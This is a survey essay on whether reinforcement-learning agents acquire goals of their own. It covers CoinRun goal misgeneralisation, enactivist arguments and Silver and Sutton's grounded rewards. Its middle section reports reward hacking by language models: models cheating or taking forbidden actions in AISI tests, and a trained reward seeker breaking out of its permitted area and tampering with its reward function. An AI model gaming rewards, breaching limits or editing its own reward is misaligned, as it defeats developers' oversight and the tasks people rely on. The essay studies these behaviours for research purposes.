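The first experiments on this question used small networks and video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 and was the only source of reward. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the enemies skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

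This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new situation, the agent keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what its reward measured. The reward was correct throughout, and an agent that ran past the coin received no reward.

A toy version of the learner shows how this can happen. Let the log-odds of moving right be

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. Let x₂ stand for the end of the level, and let it always be 2 because the end is easier to detect. Both weights start at 0. In training, moving right is what earns the reward, so each update raises w₂ by twice as much as w₁. When w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the log-odds are 5 and the agent goes right 99% of the time. If someone then puts the coin on the left, the log-odds fall only to 3, and the agent still goes right 95% of the time.

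Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents went for the coin far more often if its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure to pursue the coin, and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level taught an agent to find them anywhere.

An agent that ignores the coin in these tests often bumps into it anyway, so its score can look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of cases, but an agent that couldn't see the coin got it in 55.50%. A training method designed to solve the problem raised the standard agent's rate to 71.70%.

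Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

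The most revealing experiment compared the policy of CoinRun agents with the value function that guided its training. The agents had been rewarded for getting the coin. Across 950 images, the estimated value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. The value was highest just in front of the end wall. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent seeking the highest estimated value would have stopped in front of it, but in all 114 cases the agent kept running right, straight through the wall.

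The researchers formally define goal misgeneralisation by testing whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by a fixed rule. In a small grid, the goal explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and only 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. This is a sensible way to tell competence from failure, but the test uses only the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't show that the network represents a goal.

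Cohen attributes these failures to limited ability. On this view, a more capable agent would run right once, notice that no reward came, and try the coin next. That is plausible, but only for an agent that still sees its reward. Langosco and colleagues' agents had finished training and had no way to find out that they were wrong.

### One training run, several possible motives

Mallen and Shlegeris offer a way to think about both arguments. Training strengthens whichever cognitive patterns lead to highly rewarded behaviour, and very different motives can lead to the same behaviour. They identify several kinds of motive that could earn a coding agent the maximum reward when that reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. They also describe an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

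| What the agent wants | Why it scores well in training | Likely response to the honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | It does whatever earns the most | Takes the offer |
| Some long-term result, such as paperclips | It has to score well to gain influence later | Refuses, to avoid exposure |
| A mixture of narrow things, such as passing tests and pleasing the scorer | Together they cover everything the reward measures | Depends on the mixture |

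The table leaves out wanting to do what the developers intended because an agent with that motivation may not earn the maximum reward. If a test is wrong, a correct program fails it, so an agent that wants the test to pass can earn more by writing the expected wrong answer into the code.

But training rarely pushes an agent all the way to the maximum, so where the agent starts also matters. Many current models may never have tried certain ways of cheating, and so were never rewarded for them. Wanting reward is a simple motive that works in every task, which may favour it as training becomes more varied. Narrow drives need less thought, which may favour them instead. Mallen and Shlegeris also mention that long-term aims outnumber the others, since almost any of them gives an agent a reason to score well. A commenter objected that counting possible motives means little without knowing which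 ones a network tends to learn, and this seems right. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that this selection model leaves out what happens when an AI system reflects on its own motives.

### When language models cheat

Language-model agents often score well by means their developers didn't intend. This is called reward hacking, whatever the agent's motive. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) defines it by its outcome, a poor result on the true reward after optimising an imperfect stand-in for it. A model that writes the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem may be pursuing reward or trying to make the tests pass. It may also have come to believe that the developers want this behaviour, because training kept rewarding it.

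The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also defines cheating by actions, counting a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. An automated monitor reads each run, and AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Ignorance of the rules can't explain these cases, but several motives still could. A low cheating rate also wouldn't show that a model is indifferent to reward, since a model that wanted reward would behave well if it expected to be caught.

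Models' written reasoning is better evidence, though still ambiguous. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which suggested that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. In August 2026 the evaluator METR found that agents involved in a break-in during a test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. An agent pursuing a high score would look for this information, but so would one that was unsure what its task was.

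Turner's later essay distinguishes finding unintended solutions from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually encouraged a model to rewrite its own reward function, and the model did so in well under 1% of trials. To settle whether trained agents pursue reward for its own sake, Turner proposes looking for an agent that was not taught to maximise reward, but reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one, and also tries to influence the reward signal.

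Two Anthropic studies come closer to producing an agent that pursues its training reward. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, the first, from November 2025, produced a model that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in ordinary conversation. For the second, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its permitted area to get the answers, and it was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. Before this training, the model never launched unauthorised attacks.

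This is the best evidence so far that training can produce an agent that pursues reward, or something very close to it. It counts against any claim that such agents won't appear, but not against Turner's point that training on reward doesn't produce them by definition. The researchers chose environments where cheating earned more reward, and training with fewer loopholes might produce a different kind of agent.

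The model also behaves differently from the agent in Cohen's argument. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no misbehaviour would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. This fits Cohen's exception for agents with short horizons, which have little reason to secure their reward for years to come.

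*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct test, which changes what a model believes about its reward and leaves everything else the same. Suppose one copy of a model believes that graders reward short answers, and another believes that they reward long ones. If the user asks both for the same thing and each copy's answers change to match its belief, that is evidence of reward-seeking that a cheating rate can't provide.

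### From "trained on R" to "has goal R"

*Two notions of a goal* separates a target state, which an agent steers towards, from a success metric, which measures how well it did. R is a success metric for any agent trained on it, but it may not describe what the agent steers towards. It did not for the CoinRun agent, and it nearly did for Qi and colleagues' model whenever that model faced a grader.

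People on both sides of the debate over "Reward is enough" tend to skip the question of whether a trained agent pursues its training reward. Silver and colleagues' hopes for their pebble collector and Vamplew and colleagues' fears about it both assume that the agent will still pursue pebbles when it is far more powerful than it was in training. But it might have learned to go to beaches, collect anything round, or raise the count on whatever device records its pebbles. Byrnes uses this gap between the reward and the learned goal to criticise proposals for rewards grounded in the environment.

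This result is fairly consistent with the claim that reward is enough to produce intelligence. The CoinRun agent learned to jump and dodge because this earned it reward, and it could still do both when it no longer went for the coin. But Silver and colleagues also say that abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Here that describes only how the agent got its abilities, since on the new levels it used them to run to the right.

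Training an agent on reward does not by itself show that the agent has goals of its own. One would also have to show which goal the agent has, if any, and that the goal is its own, which enactivists dispute. Alice can make Bob more likely to learn the goal she meant by varying his training, as the randomly placed coins did. But she has to think of the right variation, and in most tasks it is much harder to guess what else correlates with the reward than in a game where the coin is always on the right.

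## 2022 to 2026: can learning from reward make a goal the agent's own?

Suppose training goes well and an agent reliably pursues what its reward measured. An enactivist can still deny that the goal is the agent's own. Written out in full, the objection is:

1. In reinforcement learning, the environment emits the reward. The agent is only the decision-maker, without even a body.
2. A goal is a system's own only if its norm, the standard by which the system succeeds or fails, follows from the system's own organisation.
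3. Learning from a signal does not turn an outside norm into one that follows from the learner's organisation.
4. So learning from reward gives an agent no goal of its own.

The third step is often unstated, but the argument fails without it. Sugar also comes from outside a bacterium, yet it becomes part of the bacterium.

Three simple systems can help test the argument. One is a thermostat that switches the heating on below 20°C. The other two are copies of a program that learned to play an Atari game from its score. Engineers have frozen one copy's weights (the numbers that training adjusted), so this *frozen player* no longer learns. The other copy, the *learning player*, keeps learning from the score while people use it.

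### Is the reward really outside?

In the textbook diagram, the environment emits the reward. But the mathematics is the same if the critic is inside the organism, so we can't learn much about minds from the diagram. The boundary of the agent can also be drawn in different places. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) discuss a learner that processes its observations with a neural network. We could count the whole network and its random-number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers, and this choice can even change which policy is optimal.

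The field also has no agreed account of what an agent is. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of the environment, the Markov decision process, but none of the agent. Enactivists who find a theory of agency in the diagram are therefore criticising a theory the field has never worked out.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes that an agent's description of the world and its reward arise together from its goal, rather than being separate components as is usual. Someone looking for a letterbox, for example, divides up a street differently from someone looking for lunch. This makes reward less of an outside imposition, but it leaves open where the goal came from.

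The frozen player gives the best reason to set the diagram aside. Reward no longer affects it, yet it plays exactly as well as before. If it has a goal, that goal now depends on its weights, which are inside the agent on any ordinary definition of the agent's boundary. So the objection has to be about how the system containing those weights is organised.

### Language models and the three conditions

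*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions from *Defining Agency* to language models such as ChatGPT and concludes that these models are not autonomous agents.

A language model fails the individuality condition because its own activity does not produce or maintain it. It is even unclear whether the system is the text passing through, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it computes. The model fails the normativity condition because nothing happens to it when it answers badly. During training a loss function measures its errors, but Barandiaran and Almendros call this function "completely extrinsic" to the model's operations.

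The model only partly fails the asymmetry condition. It produces text only when prompted, but each word it writes becomes part of its next input. Developers who add memory, planning and tools give it more influence over its inputs.

Barandiaran and Almendros think such a model is more than a tool that produces meaningless text. Its training text is full of human purposes, so its output is "purpose-structured", and further training keeps that output within limits that people find sensible. But they think it has no concern for whether it succeeds.

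They cite the model's failure to notice its mistakes until somebody asks as evidence that it lacks norms, but this evidence is weak. Models trained to reason step by step often stop and correct themselves without being asked, and people miss their own mistakes too. The enactivist argument is also about what a system loses by making an error, not its ability to notice one, so a model could catch every error and still lose nothing by making one.

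Barandiaran and Almendros allow norms that don't come from metabolism. A person is also a network of habits, which last because the person keeps acting on them. A philosopher's wish to write a good paper comes from these habits, not from hunger. The learning player's skills can depend on use in a similar way. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) mentions that a well-known Atari program from 2015 lost its ability to play one game when its designers trained it on another. In a network like that, a skill lasts only while practice and reward keep renewing it, whereas the frozen player keeps its skills whether it uses them or not.

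The learning player's skills are therefore precarious in a way that the frozen player's are not. But those skills don't sustain the learning algorithm that renews them, which keeps running however badly the program plays because an engineer pays for the electricity. An enactivist should still say that the learning player has no goal of its own, though it comes closer to having one than the frozen player does.

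*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026), a recent paper in this tradition, is more cautious about where to draw the line. It observes that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but that the norms behind it have different origins. A user or designer gives the thermostat its function, whereas the parts of a cell help to maintain the cell in which they work. López-Díaz and Gershenson also warn against attributing agency to life without explaining how it arises. In their theory, agency begins when a self-maintaining system anticipates possible futures and changes how it interacts with its surroundings in response. They regard a purpose grounded in a system's organisation as one sign among several, and don't think it can separate every organism from every possible machine.

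### Could any algorithm want something?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a much stronger claim, which covers every program a computer could run. They think that a system must have needs to want something, and that only a self-maintaining system has needs. They conclude that algorithms "cannot want anything".

Roli and colleagues then argue that this limits what algorithms can do. An *affordance* is something the surroundings offer an agent with a goal, as a step affords climbing. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also hold down papers or crack coconuts. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, or deduce from its use as a paperweight that it can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues compare a program to a child with a box of Lego, who can build a vast number of things but only by joining bricks in the ways the bricks allow. An organism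 is like a child who also has sticky tape and a knife. They also think mathematical discovery depends on insights that no algorithm could have, and they conclude that algorithms cannot reach general intelligence.

The claim about ability is a prediction, and it has done badly. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Roli and colleagues say only that a program can't find anything that was not "at least implicitly" in its original categories, but this qualification makes the claim hard to refute. Whenever a program finds a new use for an engine block, one can say that the use was implicit in its training data. If improvising required wanting, a program that improvised would be evidence that programs want things. It seems more reasonable to conclude that a system can improvise without wanting anything, in which case the claim about wanting rests only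 on the argument about needs.

Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so no action comes from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter quoted in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that a language model's gigabytes of learned weights are such a history. The objection is right about the literal claim, because two copies of a network with different training answer the same question differently. Roli and colleagues could answer that the network was not keeping itself in existence during that history, but this would repeat the argument from needs.

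Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, go further and argue that agency is not computational at all. An organism lives in what they call a large world, where useful cues are scarce and ambiguous. Before it can solve a problem, it has to pick out what is relevant, and what is relevant depends on the organism as well as the world. For example, water is like syrup to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that drills its way through, while a porpoise in the same water needs a streamlined body.

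Jaeger and colleagues use the term *relevance realisation* for picking out what is relevant. They argue that a program works in a small world whose objects and rules somebody has already defined. Writing relevance itself as a search problem would require deciding which possibilities to search, which is another problem of relevance, and so on without end. Since organisms do find what is relevant, they conclude that organisms can't be doing it by algorithm alone.

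The regress stops if a system starts with a way of framing problems that it didn't have to choose. In Jaeger and colleagues' own example of a bacterium, many generations of trial and error settled which substances attract it, and they accept that it has very little flexibility. A designer or a training run can likewise give a program its initial way of framing problems.

Jaeger and colleagues also rely on a conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that no algorithm can completely capture a system whose parts produce one another in a closed loop, as the parts of a cell do. They write that the conjecture, "if true", would refute the view that all physical processes are computable. Because it is still a conjecture, it can't by itself settle whether organisms are computable.

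Jaeger and colleagues' comparison with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems is an analogy, not a proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and they ask whether it is surprising that the world can't be completely formalised either. But limits of this kind don't separate organisms from programs, because programs are algorithms and have such limits too. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

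Jaeger and colleagues concede that an algorithm may approximate aspects of a living system, which makes it hard to say what observation would count against their view. *Realize What Matters* (2026) translates relevance realisation into computational principles for organising large amounts of context, which Jaeger and colleagues would regard as mimicry. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger still presented relevance realisation as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

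Whether an agent's behaviour can be computed also seems irrelevant to whether its goals are its own. If biologists could simulate a cell perfectly, the real cell would still need sugar, and the simulated cell would still not produce the computer it ran on. A robot would not have needs just because nobody could compute its behaviour. The strongest argument against machine goals is therefore the older one from self-maintenance, which doesn't depend on the claim about algorithms.

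### How learning could create a norm

The opposing case attacks the idea that learning can't turn an outside signal into a norm of the system's own. It goes back to the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only learning can put thought in charge. Butlin explains this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

- When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state.
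- The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets, which turn out to be good to eat.

After this, the state has the function of indicating red pellets, and it can fail to do so correctly. If the bird pecks at a red bead, it has made a mistake by a standard that its own learning established. The thermostat also has an internal state that occurs when it is cold and turns on the heating, but a designer connected that state to the heating, so Dretske does not count the thermostat as an agent.

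The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin accepts that this question needs a fuller answer. Part of the answer may be that a learning system depends less on what its designer knew.

Butlin objects that Dretske's test is too easy to pass. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label photographs through training that compared its answers with the correct ones. It has internal patterns that correlate with pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" because of them, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Its answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.

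Reinforcement learning is different because it can favour an action for what the action makes possible later. In Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate Q of the return from each action in each state, and after every step it moves that estimate towards

R + γQ(s′, a′)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the best action there. Suppose picking up a key scores nothing and opening a door with it scores 1. Let γ = 0.9, start both estimates at 0, and move each estimate halfway to its target every time. The program updates the key's estimate before it reaches the door:

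| Attempt | Value of taking the key | Value of opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The key's value rises towards 0.9 although picking it up never scores a point. The program learns to pick it up because this has led to reward later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value* and makes it the test of agency. A program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best fails the test, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A planner that works entirely from a model supplied by a programmer also fails, because it hasn't learned anything.

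The account of norms comes from the philosophy of biology. On a common view, the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts were selected for pumping it. But something can persist because of its effects without having a function. A leak in a gas pipe, for example, may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, yet poisoning people is not the leak's function. So Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in naming particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

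Parts of a system can have functions, but Butlin attributes goals only to whole systems. A system has a goal if it produces its outputs because outputs of that kind have brought more reward over a period of interaction. Both Atari players therefore have goals. Freezing the weights doesn't remove the goal, because training still explains what the frozen player does.

This is a good reply to the claim that nothing from outside can become the system's own norm. If the office manager stops caring about cans, the trained robot still collects them, and on Butlin's account it still fails if it misses one. But the enactivist can accept this and answer that the robot is no worse off for having failed by that standard.

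### Reasons, copies and accidents of history

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung reports a further argument from a later article by Butlin, which concerns *model-based* learners. These learners predict which state each action will lead to, assign values to those states, and choose actions using both the predictions and the values. Butlin argues that they act for reasons because they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, "given their goals".

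Dung thinks this standard is too low. The human brain makes similar calculations when it controls an arm, and people don't reflect on these calculations or even know about them. Dung suggests that acting for reasons in the full sense requires beliefs and may also require the ability to examine one's reasons and endorse or reject them. The words "given their goals" also show how much Butlin's argument depends on the historical account. A model of the game explains why taking the key is a sensible way to open the door, but not why opening the door is the player's own goal.

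The historical account has the odd consequence that a copy of an agent may not be an agent itself. Suppose an engineer trains a second network to imitate the frozen player by giving it the right move for each screen. The two networks could behave identically, yet Butlin says that only the original is an agent, because only its training was sensitive to the consequences of actions. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent. An enactivist would say that it was an agent immediately, because it would need food and air from its first moment.

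Imitators are now common in practice. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how the company DeepSeek had a large model generate about 800,000 examples of reasoning and answers, then trained smaller models to reproduce them. The large model had learned from reward, so on Butlin's account it could have goals that the smaller models lack, even where their answers are indistinguishable. This is a real weakness in the account, because having a goal would then make no difference to what a model does from now on.

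### Being well predicted by a goal

On Dennett's alternative view, a system has a goal, whatever its history, if crediting it with that goal helps people predict, understand or control what it does. Dung adopts this as the minimal sense of having a goal, and adds that the behavioural patterns that make such predictions work are objective. A pocket calculator doesn't have a goal in this sense, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state. A chess program does, because people can often predict its moves better by supposing that it wants the opponent's queen. Dung even says that large language models that have only learned to predict text have the goal of predicting it accurately, whereas Butlin says that these models are not agents.

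Dennett's and Butlin's accounts can also disagree about which goal a system has. After researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, assuming that the agent wanted to reach the end of the level predicted its behaviour far better than assuming that it wanted the coin, so on Dennett's view its goal is to reach the end. On Butlin's view, training selected the agent's actions for bringing reward, so it fails by its own standard when it runs past the coin. People who want to predict what an AI system will do next need Dennett's answer. Butlin's explains why we want to say that the agent has gone wrong, and not merely that it has a different goal.

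For Dung, having a goal is only one dimension of agency. The others are *autonomy* (starting to act without being told to, and relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge), *efficacy* (affecting the world without help), planning, and acting for reasons. A system can score high on one and low on another. The Atari players start moving without a prompt and have learned to value later rewards, but they affect only a virtual world. The learning player is more autonomous than the frozen one because it can still pick up behaviour that nobody gave it. Dung's account describes these systems better than a yes or no answer about whether they are agents, but it leaves open which dimension makes a goal the system's own.

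Two proposals from 2026 base agency on how a system represents the world. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require that actions rest on beliefs and desires, follow coherently from a model of the world, and have traceable causes. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what would happen if the agent acted differently as essential to agency, and allows that artificial systems could have this ability. The Atari players are hard to classify under this second proposal because they estimate how much each available move is worth, but not what the screen would look like afterwards.

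### Does agency depend on who is looking?

Abel and colleagues suspect that there is no answer to such questions until somebody fixes a *reference frame*. They split the conditions from *Defining Agency* into four and argue that each depends on a choice:

- *Boundary.* A person using a stick to feel the way could count as an agent with or without the stick.
- *Source of action.* Whether a causal model shows a system to be the source of its actions depends on which variables the modeller includes.
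- *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can count as having exactly that goal, and one can say that a rock wants to roll downhill. Something has to separate meaningful goals from these.
- *Adaptivity.* The frozen player responds differently to different screens, so it adapts. But it always responds in the same way to the same screen, so it is also a fixed rule.

Whether a language model's training on reward passes Butlin's test depends on what counts as one output. If each word counts as an output, every output changes the next input, and the model can learn to write one word for the sake of later ones. If the whole answer counts as one output and the conversation ends there, training is more like the slot-machine problem. This ambiguity disappears for a model that runs commands and then has to deal with their results, because even its complete outputs affect what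 it sees next.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but having to choose a frame doesn't make the choice arbitrary. A train's speed depends on what one measures it against, but a passenger about to step onto the platform has a good reason to measure it against the platform. Abel and colleagues do leave the comparison of principles for choosing frames to later work, and they say they have not yet given a formal proof.

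Abel and colleagues also change the boundary requirement they are meant to analyse. *Defining Agency* requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings without an observer's help, but they start with an observer who decides where the system ends. This is fair for a thermostat, since an observer could include the boiler or leave it out. But a cell makes its own membrane, and if it stops doing so, its contents spill out wherever an observer draws the boundary. They would need to show that this physical difference also depends on a frame.

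### Facts about the player, or the meaning of "goal"?

The accounts give these verdicts:

| What having a goal requires | Thermostat | Frozen player | Learning player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its activity keeps it in existence | No | No | No |
| It learned to act for later reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| It can still learn to do so | No | No | Yes |
| A goal predicts its behaviour well | Barely | Yes | Yes |
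| It can model what other actions would lead to | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The two players differ only on the requirement that a system can still learn. On this view, a new program that presses buttons at random is already an agent, while an expert program stops being one when its engineers turn off its learning. Butlin finds this view somewhat attractive but prefers to define agents by their actions, and actions by how they were caused, so that a system's history can ground the standards that apply to it. The thermostat is rated "barely" on prediction because "it wants the room at 20°C" tells us little more than "it switches on below 20°C".

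Most of these disagreements would remain even if everyone knew exactly how the machines worked. All sides can agree that an engineer wired the thermostat, that the game score shaped both players' weights, and that neither player disintegrates when it loses. They disagree about which of these facts the word "goal" should refer to. Some related disputes are factual, such as whether a cell is computable or whether a program can improvise, but settling them would not change any entry in the table.

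The choice of meaning still matters. We need the account based on prediction to know what the frozen player will do on a new level. That account isn't enough to tell us whether losing is bad for the player, and a record of its training won't help much either. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* examines part of this problem. It asks what a state would need in order to represent something as good or bad, and distinguishes this from whether the system is conscious.

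The ownership claim is therefore true in one sense, because learning from reward can give a system a standard of success that nobody has to keep applying from outside. But it is false if owning a goal means having something to lose, which learning from reward doesn't provide by itself.

The learning player would combine the two if it had to play well to get the energy that kept its connections from decaying. Jaeger and colleagues would probably still say that its goal was not its own, because it would renew its connections but not make its own chips. Barandiaran and Almendros would find it harder to deny that the goal was the player's own, because they accept a self-sustaining network of habits as a source of norms.

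## 2025 to 2026: rewards grounded in the environment and the era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that general-purpose AI systems should learn from rewards that measure what happens in the world, rather than what people think of the systems' actions. The agents that learned to play Atari games had a reward of this kind, the game score.

Silver and Sutton had both co-written "Reward is enough" four years earlier. In their account, AI has been through an era of simulation, when agents like AlphaZero mastered games, and an era of human data, when language models learned from what people had written. They expect agents in the next era to learn mostly from their own experience. These agents would keep learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with every conversation, and would act through software, sensors and laboratory instruments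 as well as dialogue. They would also plan by predicting the effects of their actions rather than by imitating how people reason. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, the kind of idea people gave up by testing it against the world.

### Judging a recipe and tasting the cake

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's opinions. A person compares several answers and picks the best, and the model learns to give similar answers. Silver and Sutton call this *prejudgement* because the person judges the answers before anyone has seen their consequences. A *grounded reward* comes from the consequences themselves. A person can provide one as long as they are reporting an effect. For example, someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty provides a grounded reward, while an expert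 who scores the recipe is prejudging it.

Suppose a health assistant can recommend evening runs or afternoon naps to a user who sleeps badly. An expert gives the runs 8 out of 10 and the naps 5. If the user tried both, the runs would lower her resting heart rate by 2 beats a minute and the naps by 5. An assistant trained on the expert's scores will recommend runs however long it trains, because runs earn a higher reward even though naps are the better advice. Silver and Sutton call this limit "an impenetrable ceiling".

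A model trained on human judgments does have a ceiling, set by how well the judges can recognise a good answer in advance. This is fairly easy with jokes and very hard with new drugs. The model can still surpass what the judges can do themselves. Most people can tell a good joke from a bad one even if they can't write a good one, so a model trained on their choices could become funnier than any of them.

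Grounded rewards also have the drawback of delay. An expert can score a Spanish lesson in a minute, but the exam result may come a year later, after hundreds of lessons, and the tutor then has to work out which of them helped. Silver and Sutton accept that experience of the physical world takes time. They count this as a possible safety benefit, because drug trials can't be completed overnight and the wait may slow an AI system's self-improvement.

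### "Improve my fitness"

Many signals in the world could serve as rewards, such as profit, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. The difficulty is choosing the ones that match a particular user's goal. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number as the reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who types "improve my fitness", or return exam results for one who types "help me learn Spanish".

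They don't give a formula, but a weighted sum is the simplest case:

r = w₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + w₂ × (extra hours of sleep) + w₃ × (extra thousands of steps)

Suppose the network starts with all three weights at 1, and the agent is choosing between two plans:

| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep | Extra steps | Reward at weights 1, 1, 1 | Reward at weights 1, 2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
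| Long walks before dawn | 1 | −1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Short walks, earlier nights | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |

At first the agent recommends long walks before dawn. After a week the user says she is exhausted. The system treats this as a sign that the reward was wrong, so it raises the weight on sleep to 2 and lowers the weight on steps to 0.5. Short walks now earn more reward, so the agent changes its advice.

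Silver and Sutton describe a *bi-level optimisation* in which the agent changes its behaviour to get more reward at the lower level, and the system changes the reward to get better feedback from the user at the upper level. A small amount of human data can therefore direct a large amount of learning. For example, a user might give one rating a week, while a wristband that measures her heart rate every minute supplies 10,080 readings in that time.

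This is close to Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward, with the user's satisfaction in place of evolutionary fitness. Silver and Sutton make a similar connection in a footnote, saying that the human feedback can also be viewed as the agent's single overall reward and the network's output as an intrinsic reward that serves it. But Singh and colleagues could test candidate rewards in thousands of simulated lives, while the user has only one life and must notice that something is wrong while she can still correct it.

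Silver and Sutton still say, as they did in 2021, that one grounded signal may be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence, because achieving a simple goal in a complex world takes many skills. But they now say that pursuing a single signal doesn't seem to give users a system they can steer towards whatever they want. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become very intelligent, but it wouldn't help a user who wanted to learn Spanish.

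This gives Vamplew and colleagues much of what they asked for. The network takes in many separate signals, and people adjust the priorities after seeing the results. But the agent still receives one number, so unless it also records each signal, it has the problem with changing priorities that Vamplew and colleagues described.

### A hundred million proofs

Silver and Sutton's main evidence that the new era has begun is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that in 2024 became the first to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system, which checks every step of a proof against fixed rules.

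They also cite DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose developers wrote that they gave it the right incentives rather than teaching it how to solve problems. For one version, DeepSeek rewarded a pretrained model for correct, properly formatted answers, without giving it examples of reasoning to copy. The model's first-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

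Both are good evidence that a model can improve well beyond the examples it started with when something reliable checks its work. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof checker is fast, consistent and very hard to fool. None of this is true of a heart-rate monitor or a Spanish exam. AlphaZero had these advantages too, and Silver and Sutton concede that agents like it never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world.

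### Does reward add ability or draw it out?

Neither program learned from reward alone. DeepSeek's model had already been trained on a vast amount of text. Without that, reward training would have made no progress, because a network choosing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a particular three-token answer about once in 125 trillion tries. This raises the question of whether reward gives a language model new abilities or only brings out what it learned from human text.

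Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reward-trained models with their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They varied the number of tries per problem and counted a problem as solved if any try was right. The reward-trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and often overtook them with a large number of tries, such as 256.

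A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first problem in 30% of tries and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of tries and never solves the second. With one try per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. Training has made the model more reliable on the first problem but removed the variety that occasionally solved the second.

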